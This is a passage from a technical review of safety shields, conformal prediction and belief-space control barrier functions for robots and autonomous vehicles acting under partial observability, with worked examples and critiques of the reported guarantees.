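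Scarbro and Mangal's own shield uses the probabilities that the supports leave out. It starts with a list, for each state, of the actions that would be safe if the aircraft's state were known. It allows an action if, under the current belief, the probability that the action is on the true state's list is at least β. Scarbro and Mangal estimate the network's error rates from a limited set of labelled images, so they give each rate as an interval. The shield therefore tracks a range of beliefs and tests each action against the worst one.

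In their worked example, the probability of the first of two states is between 0.4 and 0.6. The next observation has a probability of 0.7 to 0.9 in the first state and 0.2 to 0.4 in the second. The lowest possible updated probability of the first state is

0.4 × 0.7 / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) ≈ 0.54

and the highest is 0.87. An action that is safe only in the first state passes if β is 0.5 but not if it is 0.6.

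If the true error rates lie within the intervals, the aircraft stays safe for H steps with probability at least (βγ)ᴴ, where γ is the lowest probability that an action on the list keeps a safe aircraft safe for one more step. In the tests, γ was 1 and the strictest β was 0.95, so the lower bound on the probability of staying safe for a 20-step taxi run was only 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36.

Scarbro and Mangal simulated 200 runs for each setting and counted how many failed and how many got stuck because the shield blocked every action. At the setting with the fewest failures, 25.5% of taxi runs failed with their interval shield and 21.5% got stuck. With a version that tracked a single belief and ignored the intervals, 35.5% failed and 15.5% got stuck. On an obstacle grid with 50 states and only three observations, 6% of runs failed with the interval shield and 80% got stuck, while nearly all runs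 got stuck with the support-based shield. On a pole-balancing task where observations almost identify the state, all the shields did about equally well. The interval shield was too slow for a refuelling problem with 344 states, and the support-based shield had too many supports to consider.

*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) also aims for a probability of safety over a limited number of steps, because earlier POMDP shields covered only almost-sure safety over unlimited runs. It lists a separate drawback of those shields, which is that the robot must compute a belief. Conformal prediction can instead turn the network's output into a set of possible states. On the taxi task, Scarbro and Mangal's conformal shield failed in 12.5% of runs and got stuck in 85.5%, while their interval shield failed in 32% and got stuck in 46%. Neither result would be acceptable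 for a real aircraft, and better perception would probably help more than a better shield.

A shield with memory can also enforce a limit on the whole run. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a shield that tracks a "violation budget", the probability of breaking the specification that is still allowed for the rest of the run. This resembles the remaining risk that a chance-constrained planner carries forward. Teams of robots are harder to shield because each robot needs a shield that works with its own observations. In *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2026), such a local shield reports a failure when it has no action it can guarantee is safe.

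### Continuous positions and actions

The winning regions discussed so far apply to finite models, but a real robot's position and turning angle can vary continuously. *Solving Partially Observable Safety Games via Symbolic Memory Abstractions* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot approaching a wall with two doors, one at heights between 0 and 1 and the other between 2 and 3. The robot passes a beacon once and receives a reading of its height with an error of either +1 or −1, but never learns which. At every later step, it can move up or down by at most 1.

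The robot has infinitely many possible beliefs, but it needs to remember only one number, w, which is the beacon's reading plus the robot's movements since that reading. The robot's true height is either w − 1 or w + 1. If it steers w to a value between 1 and 2, one of these heights is in the lower door and the other in the upper door, so the robot gets through without finding out which error the beacon had.

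Pan and colleagues' program finds such a memory variable automatically, then computes the values from which the robot can stay safe. Of 30 problems, including ones with drones and landers, it solved 29, either by finding a safe strategy or by proving that none exists, with a median time of 15.6 seconds. The program produces a complete strategy rather than a shield, but the set of safe memory values could serve as W. It deals only with safety and treats the environment as an opponent that may choose any possible outcome.

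### Specifications that change during the run

A robot in an unfamiliar building discovers obstacles as it moves, and each discovery changes the set of unsafe states. Corsi and colleagues assume that the robot knows its own position but can see obstacles only within a small square around it. A square of 20 by 20 cells has 2⁴⁰⁰ possible arrangements of obstacles, too many to prepare a shield for each, so they prepare 400 shields, one for an obstacle in each cell.

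When the robot sees several obstacles, it keeps only the actions that all the corresponding shields allow. As with Carr and colleagues' regional shields, this may leave some positions with no allowed action. The algorithm therefore removes those positions, then any actions that could lead to them, and repeats until every remaining position has a safe action.

The robot must also switch safely from one shield to the next, since a new obstacle may appear just outside its view. Corsi and colleagues treat everything beyond the visible square as a wall, so each shield can keep the robot safe inside the square indefinitely. If the next shield has no safe action for the robot's new position, the robot keeps using the old shield until it finds one that does.

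The tests covered 70 random navigation problems at each of three grid resolutions. Preparing the shields took between 3 and 19 minutes, and updating them was up to five times faster than computing new ones. But average update times still ranged from a fraction of a second to a few seconds, while decisions in the robot's model are 0.1 seconds apart. A real robot would have to slow down or stop while it waited for an update. The simulated robot also got stuck at times.

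*Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) deals with a different change, where the environment stops behaving as the designer assumed. The system detects the broken assumption at runtime, repairs the specification and computes a new shield. Corsi and colleagues' method does not make such repairs, and its safety proof requires all obstacles to be stationary.

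## Avoiding people, vehicles and other moving obstacles

A shield computed before the run relies on the dangerous places staying where they are, but a pedestrian crossing the robot's path moves at every step. The designer could add each person's position to the state, but 20 people on a grid of 100 cells can stand in 10⁴⁰ arrangements. The model would also have to include every move a person might make. If people may turn in any direction at any moment, almost nowhere near them is safe with probability one.

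Planners work out what is safe while the robot is moving, using an estimate of what others will do. The robot may see a person without knowing where that person will be in two seconds or where they are trying to go. It may also be unable to see someone standing behind a parked van. Researchers handle prediction errors, hidden intentions and hidden people with different methods, which give different guarantees.

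### A shield rebuilt at every step

Sheng, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Safe POMDP Online Planning among Dynamic Agents via Adaptive Conformal Prediction*, extend shielded POMCP to moving obstacles by building a new shield at every step. Their robot moves north, south, east or west on a grid. It usually travels two cells and sometimes only one, and it knows its position only to within a block of two by two cells. It must keep a minimum distance, the buffer, from everyone. At each step the planner does the following:

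1. A neural network trained on recorded walks predicts where each pedestrian will be one, two and three steps ahead.
2. Adaptive conformal prediction uses recent prediction errors to draw a circle around each predicted position.
3. The planner lists the belief supports that the robot could reach within three steps. For the third step, it keeps those in which every possible robot position is outside all the circles by at least the buffer. For the second step, it keeps supports that pass the same test and have an action that can lead only to supports it kept for the third. It then does the same for the first step.
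4. POMCP searches with the shield checking actions inside the simulations, as it did with static obstacles, but only for the first three steps.

The circle for predictions one step ahead depends on the last 30 errors. The planner sorts them and takes the one at rank ⌈31(1 − λ)⌉ as the radius. After each step it updates λ:

λ ← λ + α(δ − m)

Here δ is the permitted failure rate, 0.05, and α is a learning rate of 0.0008. The variable m is 1 if the pedestrian ended up outside the circle and 0 otherwise. A miss lowers λ, which raises the rank and tends to widen the circle.

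In the paper's example, the network predicted that a pedestrian would be at (16.650, 9.682), and the pedestrian is actually at (16.702, 9.726). The error of 0.068 cells is within the current radius of 0.736, so λ rises from 0.0495 to 0.04954. The new rank is ⌈31 × 0.95046⌉ = 30, so the radius is the largest of the last 30 errors, which is still 0.736. For predictions two steps ahead, the radius is 1.329.

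With these settings, λ has little effect on the circle in the short run. If λ starts at 0.0495, raising the rank would take 23 misses in a row, and lowering it would take 376 successes in a row. The circle adapts mainly because the window of 30 errors moves forward. One large error widens the circle at once and keeps it wide for the next 30 steps.

The example uses a buffer of two cells. A simulated run takes the robot east from (17, 5) to (18, 5), which is safe, and then north to (18, 7). The move north would put the robot 2.74 cells from the network's predicted position for the pedestrian after two steps. The shield requires the buffer plus the radius, or 3.33 cells, so it removes that move. A shield that treated the prediction as exact would require only two cells and would allow the move.

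### Tests on recorded pedestrians

Sheng and colleagues tested the method on recorded pedestrian tracks from three datasets (ETH, Hotel and GC). They used a buffer of half a cell and ran each method 100 times for each crowd size. They compared the full method with ordinary POMCP and with a shield that ignores prediction errors. Each table entry gives the share of time the robot kept its distance, the average closest approach in cells, and the travel time in seconds.

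| Dataset and people | No shield | Shield without error regions | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETH, 45 | 89.3%; 0.28; 21.1 | 94.3%; 0.39; 21.5 | 97.4%; 0.51; 22.1 |
| ETH, 65 | 87.2%; 0.24; 21.2 | 94.3%; 0.36; 21.9 | 96.7%; 0.42; 22.6 |
| Hotel, 35 | 94.4%; 0.42; 20.1 | 96.9%; 0.54; 20.3 | 98.8%; 0.80; 20.6 |
| Hotel, 55 | 92.1%; 0.36; 20.2 | 95.7%; 0.48; 20.3 | 98.2%; 0.60; 20.3 |
| GC, 160 | 91.0%; 0.22; 39.3 | 94.3%; 0.23; 67.2 | 96.3%; 0.28; 71.4 |
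| GC, 200 | 89.5%; 0.22; 39.6 | 93.1%; 0.20; 65.7 | 95.1%; 0.25; 74.3 |

The full method stayed above its 95% target at all nine crowd sizes tested, while the shield without error regions stayed above it at four. Planning took 0.35 seconds per step with the full method and 0.28 without a shield. As on the slippery grid, the penalty for a collision (10 points) was small compared with the reward for arriving (1,000 points).

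In the densest crowd, the full method halves the share of time that the robot spends too close to someone, but the trip takes nearly twice as long, so the total time spent too close falls by much less than half. Multiplying that share by the trip time gives roughly 3.6 seconds per trip, compared with 4.2 seconds for the robot with no shield and 4.5 for the one whose shield ignores prediction errors. In the ETH crowd of 45, the same calculation gives a larger drop, from about 2.3 seconds to 0.6.

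With 200 people, the closest approach averages 0.25 cells, half the required distance, with a standard deviation of 0.15. These figures are possible only if at least 70 of the 100 runs broke the distance rule at some point.

### What the 95% covers

Such runs are consistent with the guarantee that the robot will be safe at least 95% of the time on average over an endless run. A robot can meet this guarantee even if it keeps its distance for 95 steps and then spends five pressed against a pedestrian.

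For a run of T steps, the proof gives a lower bound on the average probability of being safe:

1 − δ − (λ₀ + α) / (αT)

If λ starts at 0.05, the last term is 63.5/T, so the bound is below zero for runs of 66 steps or fewer and doesn't reach 90% until 1,270 steps.

Whoever has to approve the robot will probably ask how likely it is to complete a whole trip without an incident. Even when the risk at each step is limited, it can add up over the trip. At 5% per step, the union bound, which is the sum of the risks, reaches 100% over 20 steps and so guarantees nothing. Even if failures were independent, the chance of 20 safe steps would be only 36%. To keep the sum at 5%, each step could have a failure probability of at most 0.25%. At that rate, ordinary conformal prediction needs at least 399 past errors to give a finite radius, and the window here holds 30.

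A better approach is to calibrate on whole runs. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman et al., 2025) describes planners that record the largest prediction error from each run. A 95% bound on that error covers every step of the next run at once. Nineteen recorded runs are enough for a finite radius, but it will be large because it is based on each run's worst moment. This works only if the next run resembles the recorded ones.

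The guarantee also assumes that the robot always has an action that passes the test. The planner can compute its winning regions only if the robot's current support is already winning. But it redraws the circles at every step, and one bad prediction can widen a circle enough to put the robot inside it. Dixit, Lindemann and colleagues (2022) developed these error regions in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents* and state the assumption there. In their simulations of a drone dodging a frisbee, the planning problem had a solution only 84% of the time at a permitted failure rate of 2.5%, and 81% at 5%. They attribute the failures to sudden changes in the size of the regions.

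Two more limits come from the set-up. The shield checks only three steps ahead, so it can let the robot enter a gap that closes on the fourth. The set-up also gives the robot every pedestrian's exact current position, though not its own. A real robot may fail to detect someone, and would then draw no circle around that person.

### Coverage at a single step

Sheng and colleagues say each circle contains the pedestrian with probability at least 95% at every step. They rely on a weaker theorem by Dixit and colleagues, which proves a bound only on the average over time and only for predictions one step ahead. For longer predictions, Dixit and colleagues call the circles a good measure but have no proof.

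The average guarantee comes from the original method. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, prove that the long-run share of misses approaches the chosen rate for any sequence of data. The result can be this general because the guarantee is weak. A planner that drew an infinite circle for 19 of every 20 steps and no circle on the other would also miss at most 5% of the time. Gibbs and Candès warn that a high learning rate can make their method swing between regions that are too large and too small.

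Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, show that some of this swinging is unavoidable. If each prediction independently has a 5% chance of missing, there will be about 500 misses over 10,000 steps, give or take 22. A method that holds the total closer to 500 than chance would has to raise the chance of a miss above 5% at some steps and lower it at others. They prove that this reduces accuracy at individual steps whenever the method forces the long-run error to shrink faster than 1/√T, where T is the number of steps. Adaptive conformal prediction with a constant learning rate forces it to shrink like 1/T. Their own algorithm uses ordinary conformal prediction and intervenes only when the running total of misses is about to leave the permitted range.

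*Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) presents a variant with bounds over short periods. These bounds limit the chance of a miss only if that chance varies smoothly with the method's settings. This assumption may be reasonable for a steady stream of pedestrians, but less so when a school lets out.

### When no action passes

Guo, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *CoCoNav*, add the awkward cases to the bound instead of assuming them away. Their planner first finds a path that treats closeness to people as a cost, then checks the path against the error regions. If the path fails, the planner checks a short list of prepared manoeuvres, such as waiting or turning while braking. If those fail too, the robot brakes and records that it had no certified action. The share of steps on which it is too close to someone is then at most

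δ + a correction + the share of steps with a missed pedestrian or no certified action

The robot can count the steps on which it had no certified action but not the pedestrians it missed, so someone has to estimate that number separately. The correction also shrinks slowly, roughly as 1/log T, so halving it requires squaring the number of steps, T.

In simulation, with 4 to 12 people in a ten-metre square, Guo and colleagues' robot reached its goal in at least 80% of runs in every setting and collided in at most 10%. A planner that used adaptive conformal regions as hard constraints was often too cautious to finish, and in one setting with eight people it never reached the goal in time. But Guo and colleagues ran only ten trials per setting, and ten trials without a collision are compatible with a true collision rate of about 25%. In a further test of calibration methods, the robot collided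 in two of ten runs with their method and in one of ten with the standard adaptive method, but it reached the goal only twice with the standard method. They also ran the system on a four-legged robot but give no collision figures for it.

### People who react to the robot

The pedestrians in Sheng and colleagues' tests followed tracks recorded without the robot, so they could not react to it. A replayed pedestrian will walk into a robot that a real person would step around, so the tests may overstate the danger. The tests may also understate the danger, because real people stop in front of robots and children run up to them.

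Binny and Dixit (2025) note in *Who Moved My Distribution?* that most planners based on conformal prediction assume that the people around the robot do not respond to it. If they do respond, the size of the error region affects the robot's plan, the plan affects how people move, and their movements determine how large the region should have been. Any bound calibrated on previously recorded runs may then fail. The adaptive method's long-run average guarantee still holds, because it applies to any sequence of errors, including errors that the robot provokes.

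Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues recover a guarantee for each whole run by changing the plan gradually. The robot starts with a radius certain to be large enough, for example two metres. It repeats the same plan many times and computes a new radius from the errors it records. Before switching to a new plan, it adds to this radius the greatest distance that the change could shift a pedestrian. If the errors give a radius of 0.6 metres and the change could shift someone by up to 0.2 metres, the new plan has to use a radius of 0.8 metres.

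The whole argument depends on the designer knowing in advance how strongly people can react. The method also needs a lot of data. For a failure rate of 5% with 95% confidence, its formula requires at least 600 runs of each plan. *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (2025) instead simulates how people respond to the robot's latest plan and recalculates the regions from their simulated movements. This is much faster, but the regions are only as good as the simulation.

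### Hidden intentions

A circle around one predicted position poorly represents a person who might turn left or right. If a hall's two exits are four metres apart and the prediction falls halfway between them, the circle needs a two-metre radius to cover both, and it also blocks the space between them. A POMDP planner can instead treat each person's goal as part of the hidden state and maintain a belief over the possible goals.

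In *Beyond Fixed Goal Delivery*, Gupta, Aladum and colleagues (2026) have a robot infer where people are heading as it tries to meet a moving recipient in a crowded 50-metre square, much as a hospital robot might have to meet a doctor between rooms. Each person is heading for one of the four corners, and the robot initially treats all four as equally likely. After every step, it uses Bayes' rule to raise the probability of the corners that best explain the person's movement. If a step is four times as likely for someone heading to one corner as for someone heading to any of the others, that corner's probability rises from 0.25 to 0.57, and to 0.84 after a second such step.

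The planner has half a second for each decision. It samples 50 combinations of goals for the six nearest people and builds a search tree that branches on what the robot might observe next. Unlike a planner that commits to a single path for the whole horizon, it can plan for the robot to slow down now and choose which side to pass on after seeing which way a person turns.

Gupta and colleagues compared three planners that used the same belief but could consider different actions. One searched over steering and speed together. The other two first fixed a path, one to the recipient's predicted position and the other to the current position, and then searched only over speed. With 200 people and 500 trials, the joint planner reached the recipient without coming within a metre of anyone in 97% of trials, compared with 66% for the planner that used the predicted position and 44% for the one that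 used the current position. With 50 people, all three reached the recipient about equally often. The predictive planner still reached the recipient in 96% of the trials with 200 people, so most of its failures came from passing within a metre of someone.

These results show that a planner's performance depends heavily on what it can do with its belief. They do not measure how much the belief itself helps, since all three planners had it. The test also favoured the belief, because the simulated people walked exactly as the planner's model predicted and ignored the robot. Coming too close counted as a violation only while the robot was moving, so the robot could avoid one by stopping and letting someone walk into it. The planner maximises reward with a penalty for closeness, and the 97% was measured in one simulated crowd, so neither guarantees that the robot will keep its distance.

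### Road users hidden from view

Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova (2026), in *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst*, describe three collisions involving driverless Waymo cars. In San Francisco, one car hit a passenger car hidden by a bus, and another hit a cyclist hidden by a delivery truck. In Phoenix, a third collided with a vehicle turning left across its path, which had been hidden by an SUV in the next lane. The injuries were minor, and the official reports assign no blame. Better prediction of the visible traffic would not have been enough in these cases, because the car first has to allow for road users it cannot see.

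A system can fail to account for a hidden road user even after it has seen them. *BeyondSight* (Papais et al., 2026) shows a case where one vehicle passes behind another. An existing system, SparseDrive, dropped the hidden vehicle from its picture of the scene and planned a route through the path that vehicle then took. The paper's own system kept an estimate of the hidden vehicle and left more room.

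If the car has never seen the person, its belief must include the probability that someone is there. Chen, Huang and Chen (2026), in *Towards Intelligible Human-Robot Interaction*, model a possible pedestrian behind an obstacle as a POMDP in which the person's existence, position and behaviour are all hidden. An ordinary belief update can make the car too confident that nobody is there. Suppose there is a 10% chance that someone is behind a van, and the model assumes that such a person would step out in any given second with probability 0.3. After five seconds in which nobody appears, the probability that someone is there has fallen to 1.8%, although the car still hasn't seen behind the van. If someone is waiting there for the car to pass, the model is wrong and the car speeds up while the person is still behind the van.

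Chen and colleagues prevent this by resetting particles, each of which represents an imagined pedestrian. If nobody is visible and a particle's original hiding place is still out of view, the planner moves the particle back there instead of discounting it. During planning, it also makes a small share of the imagined pedestrians surge forward, turn back or freeze. In simulation, their car had significantly fewer collisions than reactive, rule-based and reinforcement-learning alternatives. But the reset discards some evidence. If five seconds pass and nobody appears, it is less likely that someone is about to step out, and a car that always ignores this will drive very slowly past every parked van.

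Nyberg and colleagues point out that sampling-based planners also handle rare events badly. If there is a 1% chance that a cyclist is behind the bus, 50 sampled scenarios will include no cyclist about 60% of the time, just as a set of particles can lose the drop behind the doorway.

Nyberg and colleagues therefore drop the probabilities and track the set of all states that a hidden road user could be in, much like a belief support. The set grows to include everywhere a hidden road user could have moved, and shrinks when the car sees that a place is empty. If the car saw that the lane behind a bus was empty one second ago, a cyclist riding at up to 8 metres per second can be at most 8 metres into it now. Without this memory, the car would have to assume that a cyclist could be anywhere behind the bus.

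The planner then builds a tree of possible futures. In the optimistic branch, visible traffic moves as predicted and nobody emerges. Other branches cover everyone who could come into view, and the car must have a safe response to each. Planning for future observations avoids some unnecessary braking. The car can approach the junction slowly enough to stop, then speed up once it sees that the lane is clear. A planner that ignored future observations would have to treat the hidden cyclist as a threat for the whole manoeuvre.

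At a simulated junction with a blocked view, the method avoided collisions without unnecessary stops. Its guarantee covers every hidden road user who obeys the assumed traffic rules, even one who is very unlikely to be there. The guarantee also depends on the car correctly detecting and tracking everything in its line of sight. It therefore doesn't cover a cyclist who comes out from behind the bus faster than the assumed top speed, or one in plain view whom the camera fails to detect.

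## Safety filters that act on the belief in continuous control

The crowd planners in the previous section take up to half a second to make each decision. In that time, a robot driving at 2 metres per second covers a metre. To keep it safe, something has to check its commands between the planner's decisions.

Vahs and colleagues argue in their 2026 paper that a single tree search is poorly suited to handling safety together with the robot's other aims, because safety needs quick reactions while reaching a goal and gathering information need a long horizon. A search of 20 steps of 0.1 seconds each covers two seconds, which is long enough to brake but not to visit a landmark, work out the robot's position and come back. With one-second steps, the search covers 20 seconds, but the robot then holds each command for a full second. Newer planners such as Liang and colleagues' can plan much further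 ahead, but the robot still can't react until a search finishes. Vahs and colleagues therefore leave safety to a separate filter that runs much faster than the planner.

### A barrier for a known state

The filter is built on a control barrier function, a function h of the state that is zero or more in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, trace the idea to a theorem from the 1940s by Nagumo, which says that a system stays in the safe set if h never decreases at the set's edge. The modern condition also limits how fast h may fall before the system gets there. In its simplest form, it is

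dh/dt ≥ −αh

where α is a positive constant.

Suppose a robot at position x drives along a line towards a wall at 2 metres, and its command u is its speed. The barrier h(x) = 2 − x is the distance left, which shrinks at speed u, so the condition becomes u ≤ α(2 − x). With α = 1 per second, the robot may drive at up to 1 metre per second when it is 1 metre away and up to 0.1 metres per second when it is 10 centimetres away. It slows down as it approaches and never hits the wall. If a disturbance pushes it past the safe limit, h is negative and the same condition makes it back away.

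The filter can be attached to any controller. At each moment it takes the proposed command u_ref and solves

minimise (u − u_ref)² subject to dh/dt ≥ −αh

Half a metre from the wall, the filter cuts a proposed speed of 1.5 metres per second to 0.5 but leaves a proposed 0.3 unchanged. It changes a continuous command by the smallest amount that satisfies the condition, whereas a shield removes whole actions from a list. If the command has several components, finding the smallest change is a quadratic program, which a computer can solve in about a millisecond.

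The designer must account for the robot's limits when choosing h. If the command is an acceleration, h can't depend on distance alone, because a car speeding towards a wall 10 centimetres away would still have a positive h but couldn't stop in time. With a valid barrier, every safe state has at least one permitted command that satisfies the condition.

### From the state to the belief

A belief barrier function applies the same condition to the belief. Vahs, Pek and Tumova (2023), in *Belief Control Barrier Functions for Risk-aware Control*, use beliefs from an extended Kalman filter, a standard estimator that describes the belief as a bell curve. For the robot and the wall, the curve has a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. To keep 90% of the probability on the safe side of the wall, the barrier is

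h(b) = 2 − μ − 1.28σ

because 90% of a bell curve lies below the mean plus 1.28 standard deviations. This is a chance constraint that applies at each moment.

If μ = 1 and σ = 0.5, then h is 0.36, so the robot may approach at up to 0.36 metres per second. If it were certain of its position, it could approach at 1 metre per second. Between measurements, σ usually grows, which lowers the speed limit. If σ grows at 0.1 metres per second, the limit falls to 0.23 metres per second, and when h reaches zero the robot has to back away to offset the growing uncertainty.

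Vahs, Pek and Tumova tested a safety filter on a small drone that could measure only its velocity. A fan blew on the drone while a person with a gamepad tried to steer it out of a box-shaped region. As the drone became less sure of its position, the filter kept it closer to the centre, and the drone never left the region.

The method is fast because the filter optimises only the command. A quadrotor with 12 state variables has a Gaussian belief of 90 numbers, but the filter chooses only four thrusts. In 100 simulated runs past a round obstacle, the filter took 0.0017 seconds per decision and the robot never collided. An optimiser that planned 40 steps ahead under the same risk limit took 0.35 seconds per decision and had three collisions. The optimiser reached the goal sooner, in 3.35 seconds against 4.16, because the filter reacts only to the present. In 20 real flights through a corridor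 with the filter, the drone hit nothing, but it stopped in front of an obstacle and took 5 to 10 seconds to get around it.

### When a measurement moves the belief

Between measurements, the controller can predict how its belief will change, but a new measurement makes the belief jump, and no command can prevent that. Suppose the belief about the robot's position has a variance of 0.3 and just meets a 99% safety limit, and the sensor's noise has a variance of 0.1. The reading narrows the belief, which adds margin, but it may also move the mean towards the wall. There is a 9% chance that the reading puts the belief outside the safe set. The filter then steers the belief back, but the risk stays above the limit until the belief is inside the set again. By the paper's formula, an extra margin of about 0.47 metres would reduce the 9% chance to 1%.

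Vahs and Tumova (2023), in *Risk-aware Control for Robots with Non-Gaussian Belief Spaces*, extend the filter to particles, which can represent a robot that may be in either of two separate places. Their barrier is the average of h over the worst part of the belief, lowered slightly because a finite sample tends to make the tail look safer than it is. In 100 simulated runs, a filter that used only the mean position let the robot into a forbidden area 46 times. Their filter did so twice when it averaged over the worst 20% of the belief and never when it used the worst 5%. They assume that measurements do not push the belief out of the safe set.

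More recent work applies these filters to moving obstacles. *Risk-Aware Robot Control in Dynamic Environments Using Belief Control Barrier Functions* (2025) represents an object's uncertain position by samples and allows for a bounded difference between the samples and the true distribution. In *Risk-Aware Belief Control Barrier Functions over Random Finite Sets* (2026), Han, Chen and colleagues handle an unknown and changing number of objects and test their filter underwater. They also derive an explicit condition under which a measurement preserves safety, instead of assuming that it does.

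### Checking a POMDP beforehand

Barriers can also verify a finite POMDP before the robot runs. Ahmadi, Jansen and colleagues (2019), in *Control Theory Meets POMDPs*, call a belief unsafe if it gives the unsafe states a total probability above a limit λ. They then look for a barrier certificate, a function B of time and belief with three properties:

- B is negative at every possible starting belief.
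- B is positive at every unsafe belief at the time of interest.
- B never increases from one step to the next, whatever the action and observation.

If such a function exists, no run can lead from a starting belief to an unsafe one at that time. The belief update is a ratio of polynomials, so a computer can search for a polynomial B with the standard method of sum-of-squares programming. The designer can require the third property for every action, which covers all policies, or only for the actions that a given policy takes. *Verification of Uncertain POMDPs Using Barrier Certificates* (2018) applies the same approach when the model's probabilities are uncertain.

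A certificate does not generate commands, and if the search finds no certificate, the designer can't tell whether the policy is unsafe or the polynomial was too simple. A certificate limits the probability of being in an unsafe state at a given time, which is weaker than limiting the probability of ever entering one.

### Three layers

A safety filter can also leave a robot stuck, because a robot that doesn't know where it is may have no safe way forward. In their 2026 paper, Vahs and colleagues add a layer that gathers information. Their controller has three parts:

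1. A reference controller steers the mean of the belief towards the goal, as if the mean were the robot's true position.
2. An information-gathering controller changes that command so that the robot also becomes more certain of its position.
3. A safety filter makes the smallest further change that keeps the risk within its limit.

To measure uncertainty in the second layer, Vahs and colleagues use conformal prediction to find the radius of a circle around the mean that contains the true position with a chosen probability. With 2,000 particles and a probability of 95%, the radius is the 1,901st smallest distance between a particle and the mean. The robot counts as localised when the circle is small enough to fit inside the goal. Entropy, the usual measure, doesn't work here because the standard formula gives the same value for 2,000 equally weighted particles however far apart they are.

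To get there, the controller uses a belief Lyapunov function, L(b). It is positive until the robot is localised, and some command can always reduce its expected value. At each measurement, the controller picks the command closest to the reference command for which

E[L(next belief)] ≤ c L(b)

where c is a constant between 0 and 1. With a value of c near 1, the robot can put off gathering information and do it on the way to the goal.

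### Learning the Lyapunov function

Such a function is hard to write down for thousands of particles, so Vahs and colleagues train a neural network by reinforcement learning. At each step, the reward is −1 minus the amount by which the radius exceeds its target. L is the negative of the learned value, so it is roughly the total discounted penalty for getting localised. The network's output doesn't depend on the order of the particles. It needs retraining if the map changes but not if the goal does.

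A short calculation shows why L should fall. Under the best policy, L(b) equals the cost of the present step plus γ times the expected next value. Each step costs at least 1, so with γ = 0.99

E[L(next belief)] ≤ (L(b) − 1) / 0.99

This is below L(b) as long as L(b) is below 100. The argument requires the exact optimal value function, but training only approximates it. In a toy problem with two particles, Vahs and colleagues checked 10,000 random beliefs, and the required decrease held at 98.2% of those outside the target set. The robot still became localised in every run.

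Another version of the condition makes L fall by at least η on average at each measurement until L is close to zero, so the expected number of measurements is at most about L(b)/η. Vahs and colleagues tested this on a simulated robot that can locate itself only by bumping into walls. L started at about 80, and each run allowed 50 measurements. With η = 2, the robot reached its goal in 96% of 100 runs and stayed safe in 97%, and its successful paths averaged 7.2 metres. With η = 0.4, successful paths averaged 4.2 metres, but the robot stayed safe in 88% of runs. With η = 0.1, the bound is 800 measurements, and the robot reached the goal in only 82% of runs. For a starting value of 80, the paper's proof covers only values of η up to about 0.2, so it does not cover the settings that worked best.

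### From single moments to a whole run

The 2023 filters limit the risk at each moment but guarantee little about a whole trip. The new filter covers the full interval between two measurements. For each particle, it records the lowest value of h since the last measurement. It sets aside the few particles with the lowest values and applies the barrier condition to each of the others. With 8,000 particles and a permitted failure rate of 1% per interval, it sets aside 79. If at every moment some command satisfies the condition for all the remaining particles, conformal prediction implies that the robot's true path is safe throughout the interval with probability at least 99%.

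Over M measurements, the probability of staying safe is guaranteed to be at least (1 − δ)ᴹ, where δ is the permitted failure rate per interval. A ten-second run with five measurements a second has 50 intervals, so a 1% rate guarantees only a 61% chance of a safe run. In the bumper test, Vahs and colleagues had to set the rate to 10% because the robot would otherwise not have moved from its initial belief. This lowers the guarantee for 50 intervals to about 0.5%, although the simulated robot stayed safe in 87% to 97% of runs.

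To guarantee 95% safety over 50 intervals, the failure probability in each interval can be at most 1 − 0.95^(1/50), or about 0.1%. (The paper's general formula uses the permitted failure probability in place of the required safety probability, apparently by mistake.) The filter then needs at least 975 particles, and with 8,000 it could set aside only seven. A robot whose initial position is very uncertain would probably not move at all.

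The proof assumes that the particles are independent draws from the true belief and, as in the 2023 particle version, that no measurement makes a safe belief unsafe. Vahs and colleagues report that they never saw the second assumption fail. The proof also treats the particles' paths as independent of one another, but the filter chooses each command to keep those same particles safe, and the true state is not one of them. The resulting error is probably small with thousands of particles and a command of two or three numbers, but the proof does not account for it.

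### Simulations against tree search

Vahs and colleagues compared their controller with CPOMCPOW and CPFT-DPW, two planners for constrained POMDPs that adjust the penalty for constraint violations during a tree search. In the Lightdark problem, a robot starts anywhere between −10 and 10 on a line and must stop near 0. Positions beyond 10 are unsafe, and the sensor is most accurate at 10. In the Antenna problem, the robot moves in two dimensions and measures only its distance from an antenna. The table gives the percentage of 100 runs in which the robot reached the goal, stayed safe, and did both.

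| Method | Lightdark: reached, safe, both | Antenna: reached, safe, both |
|---|---|---|
| CPOMCPOW, steps of 1 s | 72, 69, 40 | – |
| CPOMCPOW, steps of 0.1 s | 52, 86, 47 | 0, 100, 0 |
| CPFT-DPW, steps of 1 s | 90, 35, 35 | – |
| CPFT-DPW, steps of 0.1 s | 66, 79, 56 | 0, 99, 0 |
| Reference controller only | 51, 100, 51 | 53, 37, 33 |
| Reference and safety filter | 51, 100, 51 | 5, 98, 5 |
| Reference and information gathering | 100, 3, 3 | 97, 41, 40 |
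| All three layers | 99, 100, 99 | 95, 98, 95 |

In Lightdark, both planners were safer with shorter steps but reached the goal less often, which supports the argument about time scales. The table also shows that the layers depend on each other. The Lightdark robot nearly always entered the unsafe area without the filter, presumably while looking for a good reading at the area's edge. With the filter but no information gathering, the Antenna robot was safe but almost never reached the goal.

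The comparison puts the tree-search planners at a disadvantage, though. They solve a different problem, limiting expected cost, and Vahs and colleagues rewarded them for being close to the goal. In both test problems the robot has to move away from the goal to find out where it is, so this reward discourages the detour it needs. A better reward might have narrowed the gap.

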